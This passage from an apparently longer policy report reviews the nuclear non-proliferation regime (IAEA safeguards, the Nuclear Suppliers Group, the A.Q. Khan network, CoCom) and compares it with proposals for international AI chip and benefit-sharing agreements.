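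Inspectors mainly compare a state's records of its nuclear material with their own measurements. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. These comparisons can reveal that material is missing from a declared site, but they can easily miss an undeclared one. Verdier describes how Iraq, a member in good standing, employed some seven thousand people on a secret weapons programme in the 1980s. After the programme was discovered, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples.

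Many members were slow to accept even the basic inspections. The treaty allows eighteen months for a safeguards agreement to take effect. According to Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, only 55 per cent of members had an agreement in force in 1995, 25 years after the treaty itself took effect. The share reached 87 per cent by 2010, though some of those agreements were lighter versions for states that reported having very little nuclear material. The IAEA had no means of checking such reports until 2005.

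### CIRUS and North Korea

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water for it. The reactor started up in 1960. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but the suppliers had no right to inspect it. India built its own plant to separate plutonium from the spent fuel, and in May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS.

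India called this a peaceful nuclear explosion. The idea seemed less strange then than it does now, because Article V of the NPT promised members the benefits of such explosions for mining and engineering. Canada considered the test a breach of India's promise and ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main suppliers began to coordinate their exports. India had never joined the NPT, so the test is better evidence about Atoms for Peace, under which a country could get a reactor in return for a promise that nobody could check.

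North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, after the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying power reactors, which it never delivered. North Korea took more than six years to bring its safeguards agreement into force, and when inspectors arrived in 1992 they found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 1993, then suspended it. In a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

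In this case the inspections worked, because the IAEA caught the discrepancy more than a decade before the test. But other governments could not agree on a response that would change North Korea's mind. The plutonium came from a reactor that North Korea built itself from a published British design, although Soviet training and an earlier Soviet research reactor had helped its scientists get started.

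North Korea is the only state to have joined the treaty and later acquired the bomb, but other members have tried. Kaplow counts sixteen states, besides the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, that had an active weapons programme at some time between 1968 and 2010. Nine of them belonged to the treaty during at least part of the programme. India, Israel and Pakistan built their arsenals without ever joining.

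### Whether civil help spread the bomb

CIRUS shows that a civil reactor can supply material for a weapon, but statistical studies disagree about how often civil nuclear help leads to one.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that civil nuclear cooperation made states more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. Even help that was not obviously risky, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the likelihood. Several published replies to the article are collected in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

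Kroenig's own book, *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), looks at a narrower kind of help, which he calls sensitive assistance. This covers weapon designs, weapon-grade material, and plants for enrichment or reprocessing, such as the reprocessing plant France helped Israel build at Dimona. States that received this help were more likely to get the bomb. That is much less surprising than Fuhrmann's result, since making the material is usually the hardest part of building a bomb, and some suppliers knew their customers wanted one.

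*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) found a similar link for technical aid from the IAEA, which also runs the inspections. The aid that mattered was help with the fuel cycle, which runs from uranium mining to the handling of spent fuel. In Kaplow's paper on compliance, which uses the same measure, each additional fuel-cycle project multiplied the odds that a treaty member was pursuing weapons by about 1.7 to 1.8. For a state whose odds were 1 to 99, one project would raise them to a little under 2 to 99, and three projects to between 4.5 and 6 to 99. Most recipients would still be very unlikely to seek a bomb.

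Some of the association may arise because weapons programmes lead governments to ask for help with the fuel cycle. A government that already wants the option of a bomb has good reason to seek that help, and Kaplow's data include years when weapons programmes were already under way.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) found that states producing nuclear electricity, or building reactors to do so, were not significantly more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. Among the states that did pursue them, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed.

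Miller accepts that a nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also creates two political obstacles. First, the programme attracts attention, because intelligence agencies can watch its reactors and scientists, and can watch or infiltrate the foreign firms that supply it. Second, the state comes to depend on foreign fuel and parts, so it has more to lose from sanctions.

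South Korea ran into the second obstacle in the 1970s, when it arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. According to Verdier, the United States threatened to stop deliveries of fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, and promised to keep its troops in South Korea. South Korea gave up the French plant. Its civil programme had brought it closer to a bomb, but had also given the United States more supplies to threaten to cut off.

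Miller's result does not prove that energy programmes have no effect, because there are so few weapons programmes to study that even a fairly large effect might not be statistically significant. But the result is compatible with most of what the other studies found, because a nuclear power station differs from a cooperation agreement or a reprocessing plant. The evidence against sharing plants that make weapon material is strong, but it is much weaker for power reactors that run on imported fuel, provided somebody inspects them and is willing to cut off the fuel. Fuhrmann's finding on training is the hardest to reconcile with this conclusion, since engineers keep what they have learned even after a supplier stops delivering fuel.

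### Sanctions and the force of example

Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that counting only the sanctions governments imposed makes sanctions look less effective than they are, because it leaves out the states deterred by the threat. Congress made the threat of American sanctions credible in the late 1970s by writing it into law. Since then, sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have failed to stop those already under way.

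Suppose ten states are considering building a nuclear bomb, and eight of them rely on American trade and protection. Those eight never start because they expect sanctions. The other two have little to lose, so they start anyway and continue after the United States imposes sanctions. An observer who looks only at imposed sanctions sees two failures and misses the eight states that the threat deterred.

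Miller supports the argument with data from 1950 to 2000 and with the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. The states most exposed to sanctions were often also under American military protection, and so had less need of a bomb. It is therefore hard to say how much of their restraint came from the threat of sanctions alone. That threat depended on existing ties, so a supplier that has already cut a country off has lost much of its influence.

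Whether a government complies also depends on what other governments do. When the UN Secretary-General asked in 1962 on what conditions states would give up nuclear weapons, most of the sixty-two that replied said they would do so only if their neighbours did. Kaplow argues that each state will stop complying if compliance by others falls below a certain level. News of cheating can therefore lead a state to stop complying, and a decade without such news can keep it complying.

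He tested this on treaty members from 1968 to 2010, using the change in the number of violators over the previous three years. For most members the effect was negligible, because they had no interest in a bomb. Among states with a real risk of seeking one, the probability of pursuing weapons was about 25 percentage points higher when the number of violators had risen slightly than when it had fallen slightly.

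One weakness of the measure is that it appears to count all violators, so a state that starts a programme itself makes the record worse. Kaplow also ran a version that left out violations in the state's home region, and therefore the state's own, and the link remained. That result also makes it less likely that states were merely reacting to a dangerous neighbour. Still, there were never more than a handful of violators at once, and historians disagree about when some of the programmes began.

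Violations were rarer when more members were under full inspection. The regime's record affected behaviour only when at least about a quarter of members were under full inspection, presumably because an absence of reported cheating means little if nobody is looking. Better inspections therefore increase both the reassurance from a clean record and the damage from reported violations.

### Sorting states by what restraint costs them

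Verdier's model explains why a treaty with identical terms for all non-nuclear states came with so many special arrangements. It applies the idea of a member surplus, from his work with Thompson, to states that differ in how much they want the bomb. The model treats the superpowers as a single founder that offers all other states benefits in return for restraint.

A state with a dangerous rival gives up more by disarming. Verdier calls this cost *z*. By disarming, the state saves *c*, the cost of building a bomb, and avoids *d*, the penalty for staying outside the treaty. The founder therefore has to pay it at least

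*a* = *z* − *c* − *d*.

In this example, *c* is 2, *d* is 1, and there are three invented states. Arlen is at peace with its neighbours, Borva has a hostile neighbour, and Corda has fought several wars with a rival that may be building a bomb.

| | Arlen | Borva | Corda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of disarming (*z*) | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Payment needed (*a*) | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Founder's best choice | The treaty alone | The treaty plus a side deal worth 4 | Exclusion and the penalty |

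Suppose each state's restraint is worth 10 to the founder, each agreement costs 2 to negotiate, and penalising an outsider costs 1. A treaty worth 1 to each member, plus a side deal for Borva, brings the founder 20 and costs 6 in payments, 4 in negotiations and 1 for penalising Corda, which leaves 9. If the founder instead made the treaty generous enough for Borva, Arlen would also get 5, and the founder would be left with 7. Adding a second side deal to buy off Corda would leave the founder with only 1.

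Side deals become more attractive as the number of easy cases like Arlen grows. With sixty of them, raising the treaty's payment from 1 to 5 would cost an extra 240 and save only the 2 spent negotiating with Borva. In Verdier's view, this is why the superpowers promised military protection separately to the allies that needed it instead of writing it into the NPT.

The model also shows what inspections are worth. If *q* is the chance that a cheat escapes detection, the penalty needed to keep a member honest is

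*s* = *q*(*z* − *c*)/(1 − *q*) + *d*.

For Borva, the penalty has to be 3 if inspectors miss a quarter of cheats, 7 if they miss half and 19 if they miss three-quarters. Worse inspections therefore require harsher punishments, which governments may not be willing to carry out.

Real states fit the three groups fairly well. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco joined early and wanted little beyond civil nuclear supplies. West Germany, Japan and South Korea had American protection. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out. In Verdier's statistical analysis, a state in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour was 41 per cent less likely to ratify the treaty in any given period than a similar state without one. A superpower's promise of defence made ratification 71 per cent more likely.

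These results call for some caution, because neither rivalry nor protection had a statistically significant effect until Verdier allowed for the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries, whose members were unusually slow to join. He admits he has no ready explanation for their delay.

The model also assumes that the founder knows how much each state gives up by showing restraint, but a government can exaggerate this. Kaplow cites a 1974 memo in which Japanese defence officials argued that being able to build a bomb would make the United States offer Japan a stronger nuclear guarantee. Side deals can therefore reward states for staying close to having a weapon.

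Security guarantees can also undermine the treaty's other promises. India's condition for joining was disarmament by the nuclear powers, which Article VI already committed them to negotiate. But the United States could not have given up its arsenal without weakening the protection that kept its allies from building their own. The guarantees that kept those allies in the treaty therefore helped to keep India out.

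### The same exchange for AI

The AI proposals modelled on this bargain differ in what they offer, and even more in what somebody would have to inspect.

| Arrangement | What a participant gets | What it accepts | What inspectors would need to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Civil nuclear technology | No nuclear weapons | Nuclear material and sites |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Large numbers of the most advanced AI chips | Rules for training frontier models | Chips, data centres and developers' safety tests |
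| Chips for Peace | A share in the benefits of AI | Safe development, and no high-risk models for outsiders | Developers' practices and the security of weights |
| Conditional benefit sharing | Compute, use of models or money | Common safety standards | Whatever the standards require |

Haydn Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is the closest copy of the nuclear bargain. Members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that an international AI agency had found compliant with its safeguards. A state that failed to comply could regain access by meeting the standard later. The agreement would not cover small purchases or ordinary computer chips.

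The agreement would begin with a register that tracks each advanced chip from factory to disposal. Belfield thinks reports from NVIDIA, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start one. Random audits would then check for missing chips. Later chips might contain hardware that confirms their location or limits how many can work together. For the largest data centres, the agency could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response might mean that the chip was being used for an undeclared training run.

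Such a test shows whether a chip is busy, but not what it is being used for. Eight kilograms of missing plutonium is a serious finding whatever the explanation, but an inspector who finds ten thousand busy AI chips still has to learn whether they are being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. The proposed agency would therefore also need to see companies' risk assessments and test results, which the companies have commercial reasons to protect.

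In one respect the agreement would be fairer than the NPT, because the inspections would fall mainly on the countries that train frontier models, starting with the United States. The penalty would be less fair, because losing access to chips would hurt an importer such as Saudi Arabia far more than a country whose own companies design them. Belfield concedes that states might resent the hierarchy, as they do under the NPT, and that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip production. He also expects that China would probably stay out at first. In Verdier's terms, one of the two leading AI powers would then be in Corda's position. The NPT could function without India, but an agreement on frontier training that China hadn't joined would leave out a large part of what it was meant to control.

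One advantage of chips over reactors as a reward for accepting inspections is that new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years, so a state that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying. North Korea could leave the NPT and keep its reactor running, but a state that left a chip agreement would fall behind unless it found another supplier.

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) takes its name from Eisenhower's programme. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Dennis and colleagues, describes it as a proposal for an alliance of countries committed to developing AI safely and to keeping high-risk frontier models from non-members. Keeping models from non-members would be hard to verify because, unlike plutonium, a model's weights can be stolen without anything going missing. Inspectors could examine how well a developer guards its weights,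 but they could not confirm by taking inventory that nobody else had a copy.

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, consider sharing a wider range of things, including the resources for building AI (compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. They also distinguish three motives for sharing: economic development, technological independence for poorer countries, and the sharer's own foreign policy. The inspection bargain falls under the third, because a donor that only wants to reduce poverty has no need to make a clinic's use of a medical model depend on the AI laws of the clinic's country.

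Money would be the safest reward, since a supplier can stop paying it and the recipient can't use it directly to train a model, although it can buy compute. Teaching people skills would be the hardest reward to reverse. Dennis and colleagues mention the IAEA's technical cooperation as a precedent for building AI skills abroad. Given Brown and Kaplow's results, a supplier following that precedent would do well to distinguish between teaching people to apply AI in farming or medicine and teaching them to train frontier models.

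Sharing could also intensify the competition it was meant to reduce. Dennis and colleagues note that a country far behind the leaders may decide that racing is pointless, but that help that narrows the gap could persuade it to try. Sharing money or finished services would carry less of this risk than sharing knowledge of training methods.

A country that gave up its AI plans in exchange for access would be worse off than before if the supplier later withdrew that access. Dennis and colleagues expect that sharing schemes will need a way to hold suppliers to their commitments. The nuclear regime offers little guidance on this, because the IAEA checks what recipients do with nuclear material, but no inspector checks whether suppliers have delivered the exchange that Article IV describes.

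## The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The NPT leaves each supplier largely free to choose its customers. Since 1975 the main suppliers have coordinated those choices through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. A country can buy from members without joining if it meets the group's conditions, but only members set those conditions.

### Why the exporters met in London

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. After the test, the United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to talks, and the seven countries began meeting in London in 1975.

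Exporters already had a forum, the Zangger Committee, which since 1971 had been working out what equipment NPT members could sell only under inspection. But France, which had not joined the NPT and considered it discriminatory, objected to linking its exports to the treaty. The Americans therefore wanted talks with no formal connection to the NPT. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) reconstructs those talks from British government files.

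The seven soon agreed on a list of equipment that they would export only under safeguards. Canada, Britain and the United States also wanted to sell only to countries that accepted full-scope safeguards, which cover every nuclear site in a country, including those it has built itself, but France refused.

The group also chose its members on political grounds. It considered inviting Australia, which had uranium to sell, but feared that it would then have to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon. It also discussed admitting customers, possibly including India and Pakistan, but reached no decision.

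Fifteen governments published the group's guidelines in 1978, but by then they had stopped meeting. France feared that another meeting would convince developing countries that the suppliers were ganging up on them, and the new Carter administration cared more about stopping the spread of reprocessing and pursued that goal elsewhere. The full group did not meet again until March 1991, out of concern about Iraq's secret weapons programme. France was by then preparing to join the NPT. In April 1992, in Warsaw, the members made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new exports to any country without recognised nuclear-weapon status.

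### How the rules work

The group describes its own rules in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Its trigger list covers items designed specially for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and enrichment plants. The list gets its name because selling any of these items triggers a demand for safeguards. A dual-use list, agreed in 1992, covers goods with ordinary industrial uses that could also help make a bomb. Since 2004 members have also agreed to control unlisted goods if the buyer may want them for a weapons programme.

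Each government still decides on its own exports. If Germany refuses to let a company sell a precision machine tool to a suspicious buyer, it notifies the other members. If the buyer then tries to get the same tool from an Italian manufacturer, Italy must consult Germany before approving the sale. Italy can still approve it, but can't claim to be unaware of Germany's refusal.

Members adopt rules by consensus, so any one of the 48 can block a change. The guidelines have legal force only through each member's export laws. The group has no secretariat or general budget, and no agreed penalty for a member that ignores the guidelines.

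The Warsaw decision also let members make some exports on safety grounds and honour existing contracts, as British officials noted at the time. Russia later relied on both exceptions to supply India, and whether China's sales to Pakistan were allowed would depend on what counted as an existing contract.

### The effect on weapons programmes

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that nuclear weapons spread faster when suppliers compete. A buyer with several sellers to choose from can get weaker conditions as well as a lower price. India took advantage of this competition in the 1950s, when its officials kept American diplomats unsure about a Soviet offer and made Britain and France compete to supply a research reactor.

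In Gheorghe's account, great powers can stop this competition by making suppliers follow common rules. They find it easiest when there are few of them and their rivalry is mild. The record from 1945 to 2014 fits:

| Period | Great powers | New nuclear-weapon states | Average years per new state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 | 4.3 |
| 1975–1990 | Two, on better terms | 2 | 8 |
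| 1991–2014 | One | 1, while South Africa gave up its weapons | 24 |

The slowdown has other possible explanations. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would almost certainly have built the bomb whatever exporters did, so counting them makes the early rate look higher. The NPT took effect only five years before the group's first meeting, and the American sanctions threats that Miller studied became credible soon after the meeting.

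South Korea's attempt to buy a French reprocessing plant shows more directly how coordination worked. American analysts had estimated that South Korea could have a bomb within ten years. The United States threatened South Korea and also put pressure on the sellers. France agreed to withdraw if someone compensated it, and Canada threatened to withhold the reactors that South Korea also wanted. South Korea began to back down in January 1976. By Gheorghe's account, the group adopted its guidelines that same month, so American pressure probably mattered more than the written rules.

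Romania had more success. Its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, wanted the option of building a bomb. In 1978, the year the guidelines came out, a French company sold Romania shielded chambers for handling spent fuel, at a lower price and with lighter inspections than an American firm had offered. Romanian scientists used them to extract some plutonium in 1985. Gheorghe credits the group with keeping Romania from going much further, but the programme ended only after a revolution overthrew Ceaușescu in 1989.

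Gheorghe calls the group highly effective from the mid-1970s onwards. That is hard to reconcile with Stewart's finding that it held no full meeting for more than thirteen years and had no common controls on dual-use goods. Gheorghe's figures on nuclear transfers also cover whole plants but not components, and Pakistan was buying components.

The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch argues more modestly in *Frustration and Delay* (2019) that supply controls can matter even when they do not stop a nuclear weapons programme, because they push it onto slower and more difficult routes. Leaders keep reviewing a programme as costs and threats change, so each year of delay gives them another chance to slow it down or give it up.

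Pakistan fits this argument only in part. France cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant there too, which closed off the easiest route to plutonium, but Pakistan's leaders then put their main effort into uranium enrichment.

### The A.Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to URENCO, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He took URENCO's centrifuge designs to Pakistan, where he ran the enrichment programme from the mid-1970s. He bought the parts from URENCO's suppliers and other European firms, and by 1978 Pakistan had working centrifuges.

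Most of the parts were not on the trigger list. As early as 1976, Britain learned that Pakistan might be buying inverters, electrical devices that control motor speed and are common in industry. Only certain high-frequency models suit centrifuges, and a British trade official worried that controls would hurt ordinary exports. Britain accepted the need for controls in October 1978 and began persuading other manufacturing countries, one by one, to do the same.

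It avoided using the suppliers' group, partly because France preferred informal contacts. British officials also feared that the Soviet Union, which was a member, would use the matter to draw Pakistan closer. The group's broad membership made its rules more useful but also made it a bad place to share intelligence about a friendly country.

From the late 1980s, A.Q. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received a bomb design. In October 2003, American and European authorities diverted a ship bound for Libya and found centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, saying he had acted without his government's approval, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. Gheorghe notes that experts doubt his claim, since the Pakistani government had itself shown interest in exporting centrifuges.

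Pakistan was outside the group and had not promised to follow any of its rules. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, where the network had its trading base, were also outside. But several of the network's middlemen and engineers came from member countries, including Germany, Switzerland and South Africa, so wider membership alone would not have shut down the network.

Gheorghe treats Iran and North Korea as exceptions that show how few buyers dared to deal with outsiders. That may be so, but even two or three such buyers are a serious failure when the technology is this dangerous. In April 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every state to adopt export controls, which extended part of the suppliers' system to countries that had never joined it.

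### India's exemption

In July 2005 the United States and India announced plans for civil nuclear trade. India would not open its military sites to inspectors, so the Warsaw rule did not allow this trade. At a meeting in August 2008, members including Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland had reservations about an exemption. In September the group adopted one by consensus.

Members could now sell India nuclear goods for use at safeguarded civil sites. In return, India separated those sites from its military ones and accepted IAEA inspections there. It also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear testing, tighten its export controls and support efforts to limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing.

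Opponents worried that imported fuel would help India's weapons programme even if every imported tonne went to a power station. Suppose a country mines 500 tonnes of uranium a year and its power stations need 450, which leaves 50 tonnes for bombs. If it imports 300 tonnes for the power stations, 350 tonnes are left for bombs, and inspectors at the civil sites will find nothing wrong.

Supporters could reply that 34 years of denial had not disarmed India and that the deal at least put more of its reactors under inspection. That is a reasonable defence of the deal, but the deal still weakened the rule. At their 1995 conference, NPT members had endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition of new supply. India now got trade on easier terms than Mexico, which had renounced nuclear weapons.

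In *Eroding Multilateral Architecture and Nuclear Non-proliferation Regime*, the Pakistani diplomats Ahmed and Khan make this complaint on behalf of excluded countries. They point out that India kept some power reactors and its fast breeder reactors outside safeguards, and that its version of the Additional Protocol covers export declarations but not wider access or environmental sampling. They also object to India's 2026 uranium agreement with Canada, which had supplied the CIRUS reactor.

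Since 2009 Pakistan has blocked talks in Geneva on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, partly on the grounds that the exemption lets India build a larger stockpile. The exemption therefore made it harder to negotiate a limit that the suppliers wanted. However, no state has left the NPT over the exemption, which suggests that the damage to the rule's credibility did not much change the behaviour of countries that did not want a bomb.

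### China's reactors in Pakistan

Pakistan asked for a similar exemption and never got one, but China supplied it with reactors. Before joining the group in 2004, China had built one at Chashma, in Punjab province, and had agreed to build another. In 2010 news emerged that it would supply two more. The United States maintained that these needed the group's approval, but China argued that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them and went ahead without that approval.

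The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010) said that China applied "stringent export control measures" to nuclear goods. The two reactors began operating in 2016 and 2017. China has since supplied two much larger ones near Karachi, and construction of a fifth unit at Chashma began at the end of 2024.

All these reactors are under IAEA safeguards, so they do little to directly help Pakistan make bombs. Their sale did more harm to the Warsaw rule. An exception for existing contracts should run out as suppliers complete them, but China's interpretation allowed new projects for years after it joined. The other members had no way to stop the sales short of punishing China themselves. They had also just exempted India, which made it harder for them to insist on the principle.

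### The blocked bids for membership

India and Pakistan both applied to join in 2016. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research organisation, says they have been excluded because neither belongs to the NPT. Great-power politics has also mattered. According to Gheorghe, the United States and Russia backed India, while China opposed it and favoured Pakistan.

The group lists NPT membership among the factors that members "should" consider, not as a strict requirement, and accepts several regional treaties or an equivalent agreement instead. France helped write the original guidelines while refusing to join the NPT. Even a candidate that satisfied every factor would need the consent of all 48 members, so meeting the published criteria does not give a country the right to join.

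Ahmed and Khan want objective criteria that apply to every applicant. They argue that Pakistan has earned a place by accepting safeguards on all its civil nuclear sites, observing a moratorium on nuclear tests and aligning its export controls with the group's. They do not mention A.Q. Khan, whose sales of nuclear technology are the obvious reason to hesitate. Their proposal is still sound, because the criteria could include a country's export record and apply to India and Pakistan alike.

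The order of admission also matters, because if India joined first, it could use the consensus rule to keep Pakistan out permanently. Membership would let India help write the rules, but the exemption already allows it much of the trade that members enjoy, so China's veto hurts it less than it would have before 2008.

### The quarrel over Article IV

Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of some 120 mostly developing countries, have long complained that suppliers restrict their right to civil nuclear technology under Article IV of the NPT. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines do go further than the treaty, because they also control exports of dual-use goods and of technology, such as reactor designs. Tropepi (2026), speaking for the suppliers at that year's NPT conference, said in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* that Article III of the treaty does not cover either.

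British files also support the suspicion that suppliers protected their own interests. In 1975 one of Britain's aims was to keep the guidelines from affecting its status as a nuclear-weapon state. In the early 1990s its defence ministry worried that the new dual-use controls might make it harder to buy parts for British weapons.

Iran has long justified enriching uranium at home by arguing that its experience with Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, shows it cannot rely on foreign suppliers. In the mid-1970s the Shah's government bought an indirect 10 per cent share and lent $1 billion towards the company's plant in France, expecting a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution Iran stopped its payments and cancelled much of its nuclear programme. When it later asked for enriched uranium, France refused. The two countries settled their financial dispute in 1991 and Iran kept its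 share, but it never received any of the uranium.

Eurodif is better evidence about the risks of buying abroad than about the suppliers' group. France withheld the fuel during a dispute with Iran over money and politics, and the group's rules did not require it to do so. A need for reliable fuel also does not explain why Iran secretly bought centrifuge technology and hid its enrichment work from inspectors. Still, owning a tenth of a plant in France gave Iran no control over the plant's output. A country with a share in a foreign AI data centre could be in the same position.

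The suppliers reply that Article IV never promised unconditional access. It requires states to exercise the right in keeping with their duties not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. According to the IAEA document, members have refused listed goods to few NPT parties, and almost all refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

The suppliers have the better argument about the treaty's wording. The low number of refusals is less reassuring, because a country that expects a refusal may never apply, and members have long discouraged sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries without them. The suppliers' reply also doesn't explain their treatment of India, although the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) still lists a "common, non-discriminatory standard for transfers" among its goals.

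Countries can also reject measures they agree with because they resent being excluded. Matchett (2018) studied the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016, which were open only to invited governments. The organisers later offered three major agreements on securing nuclear material to all IAEA members, but only one attracted any signatures from uninvited countries. Excluded non-aligned countries led the criticism, while those that had attended, such as Egypt and Brazil, avoided criticising strongly. Matchett sees a similar link between membership and legitimacy in disputes over the suppliers' group.

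### The group in 2026

Rivalry among the United States, Russia and China has not stopped the group's technical work. In April 2026 the IAEA published lists with three years of agreed changes, including new limits for a type of gas-cooling machine. Members finished a five-year review of enrichment technology in 2024 and decided to leave their arrangements unchanged.

Members have found it much harder to agree on anything that affects a country's standing. They have admitted no country since Serbia in 2013. Non-members can declare that they follow the guidelines, but this gives them no rights in the group. The wider NPT system is in worse condition. Its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without consensus.

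Gheorghe predicted in 2019 that rivalry between the great powers would paralyse the group and let buyers play suppliers off against each other again. The main example was Saudi Arabia, which wants enrichment as well as power reactors. Gheorghe argued that the Saudis could turn to China if the United States or Russia demanded strict terms. Supplying an enrichment plant on lenient terms would test the group more severely than the Chashma reactors have.

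## Export clubs for computers and missiles

The Nuclear Suppliers Group could not stop China's reactor sales to Pakistan, because each member decides on its own exports. By contrast, an older club, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), let any member veto another's sale. CoCom limited what Western countries sold to the Soviet bloc from its creation in late 1949 until 1994.

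CoCom also had a definite enemy, the Soviet bloc. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that NATO governments did not expect to match the bloc in soldiers and ordinary weapons, so they relied on better technology. They would lose that advantage if their own companies sold the technology to Moscow.

### Lists, vetoes and exceptions

CoCom began work in January 1950 with seven members and eventually had seventeen, including most of NATO, Japan and Australia. It had no treaty, and its existence was secret until 1953. It never published its control lists, so researchers reconstructed them by comparing national regulations. According to *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), some European governments might not have been able to join a public arrangement, and secrecy made Soviet retaliation less likely.

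*Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes three lists, which covered weapons, nuclear equipment, and industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members argued mostly about the industrial list. They banned sales of some of its items, limited the quantities of others, and allowed the rest if the exporting country tracked how the buyer used them.

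A government could ask for an exception to a ban. If a Dutch company wanted to sell a banned computer to a Polish bank, the Dutch government would take the request to the committee's weekly meeting in Paris, where any other member, such as Canada or Greece, could block it. Members rarely did. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

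The United States was also the biggest user of exceptions, accounting for about half of those approved in the 1970s. American companies led the market in computers, which made up 63 per cent of the value of exceptions in 1977. America's allies thought this hypocritical and complained that it was slow to answer their own requests. Some suspected that Washington used its controls to protect American sales. In a prominent case in 1978, however, President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He changed his mind the next year, but a French company got the contract.

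### When the allies complied

In CoCom's early years, the United States could use aid to put pressure on its allies. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. Under a 1951 law, countries that shipped banned goods to the Soviet bloc could lose their aid, though the United States never carried out this threat. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. CoCom lasted almost forty more years, so aid cannot fully explain why the allies kept taking part.

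In *Economic Containment* (1992), a history of CoCom which Casey quotes, the political scientist Michael Mastanduno argues that the committee showed each government what the others were refusing to sell. France could turn down a Soviet order with less fear that West Germany would quietly accept it.

Compliance also depended on how much the United States asked for. After the Korean War broke out, the allies accepted a broad embargo, and the industrial list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952. By August 1954, a year after the armistice, the allies had cut it to 170. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) concludes that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members had settled on a narrow embargo of goods with clear military value.

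Discipline weakened in the 1970s as relations with the Soviet Union improved. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably made Soviet missiles more accurate. As the United States asked for more exceptions to the export rules, other governments did too, and some ignored the rules. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions, according to the National Academies.

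The allies were least cooperative when the United States wanted to restrict trade they considered civilian. In 1962 it tried to stop them from selling steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It took the proposal to NATO because it knew Britain would block it in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain ignored the decision, and Italy and Japan also kept selling. The Office of Technology Assessment estimates that the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year, and it also led the Soviet Union to make more of its own pipe.

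### The Siberian gas pipeline

Twenty years later the United States tried to stop another pipeline, this time by giving orders directly to European companies. The pipeline was to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European companies had contracts to supply the equipment. American officials objected to the cheap credit Western governments were offering and to Europe's growing dependence on Soviet gas. Supporters replied that Soviet orders for pipeline equipment might total $10 billion to $15 billion in the first half of the 1980s, according to a brief by the Congressional Research Service (1982). They thought these sales could decide whether some European industries prospered or went into recession.

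In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law, and President Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. On 22 June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. A British company that had already agreed to supply turbines built to an American design now needed American permission to deliver them.

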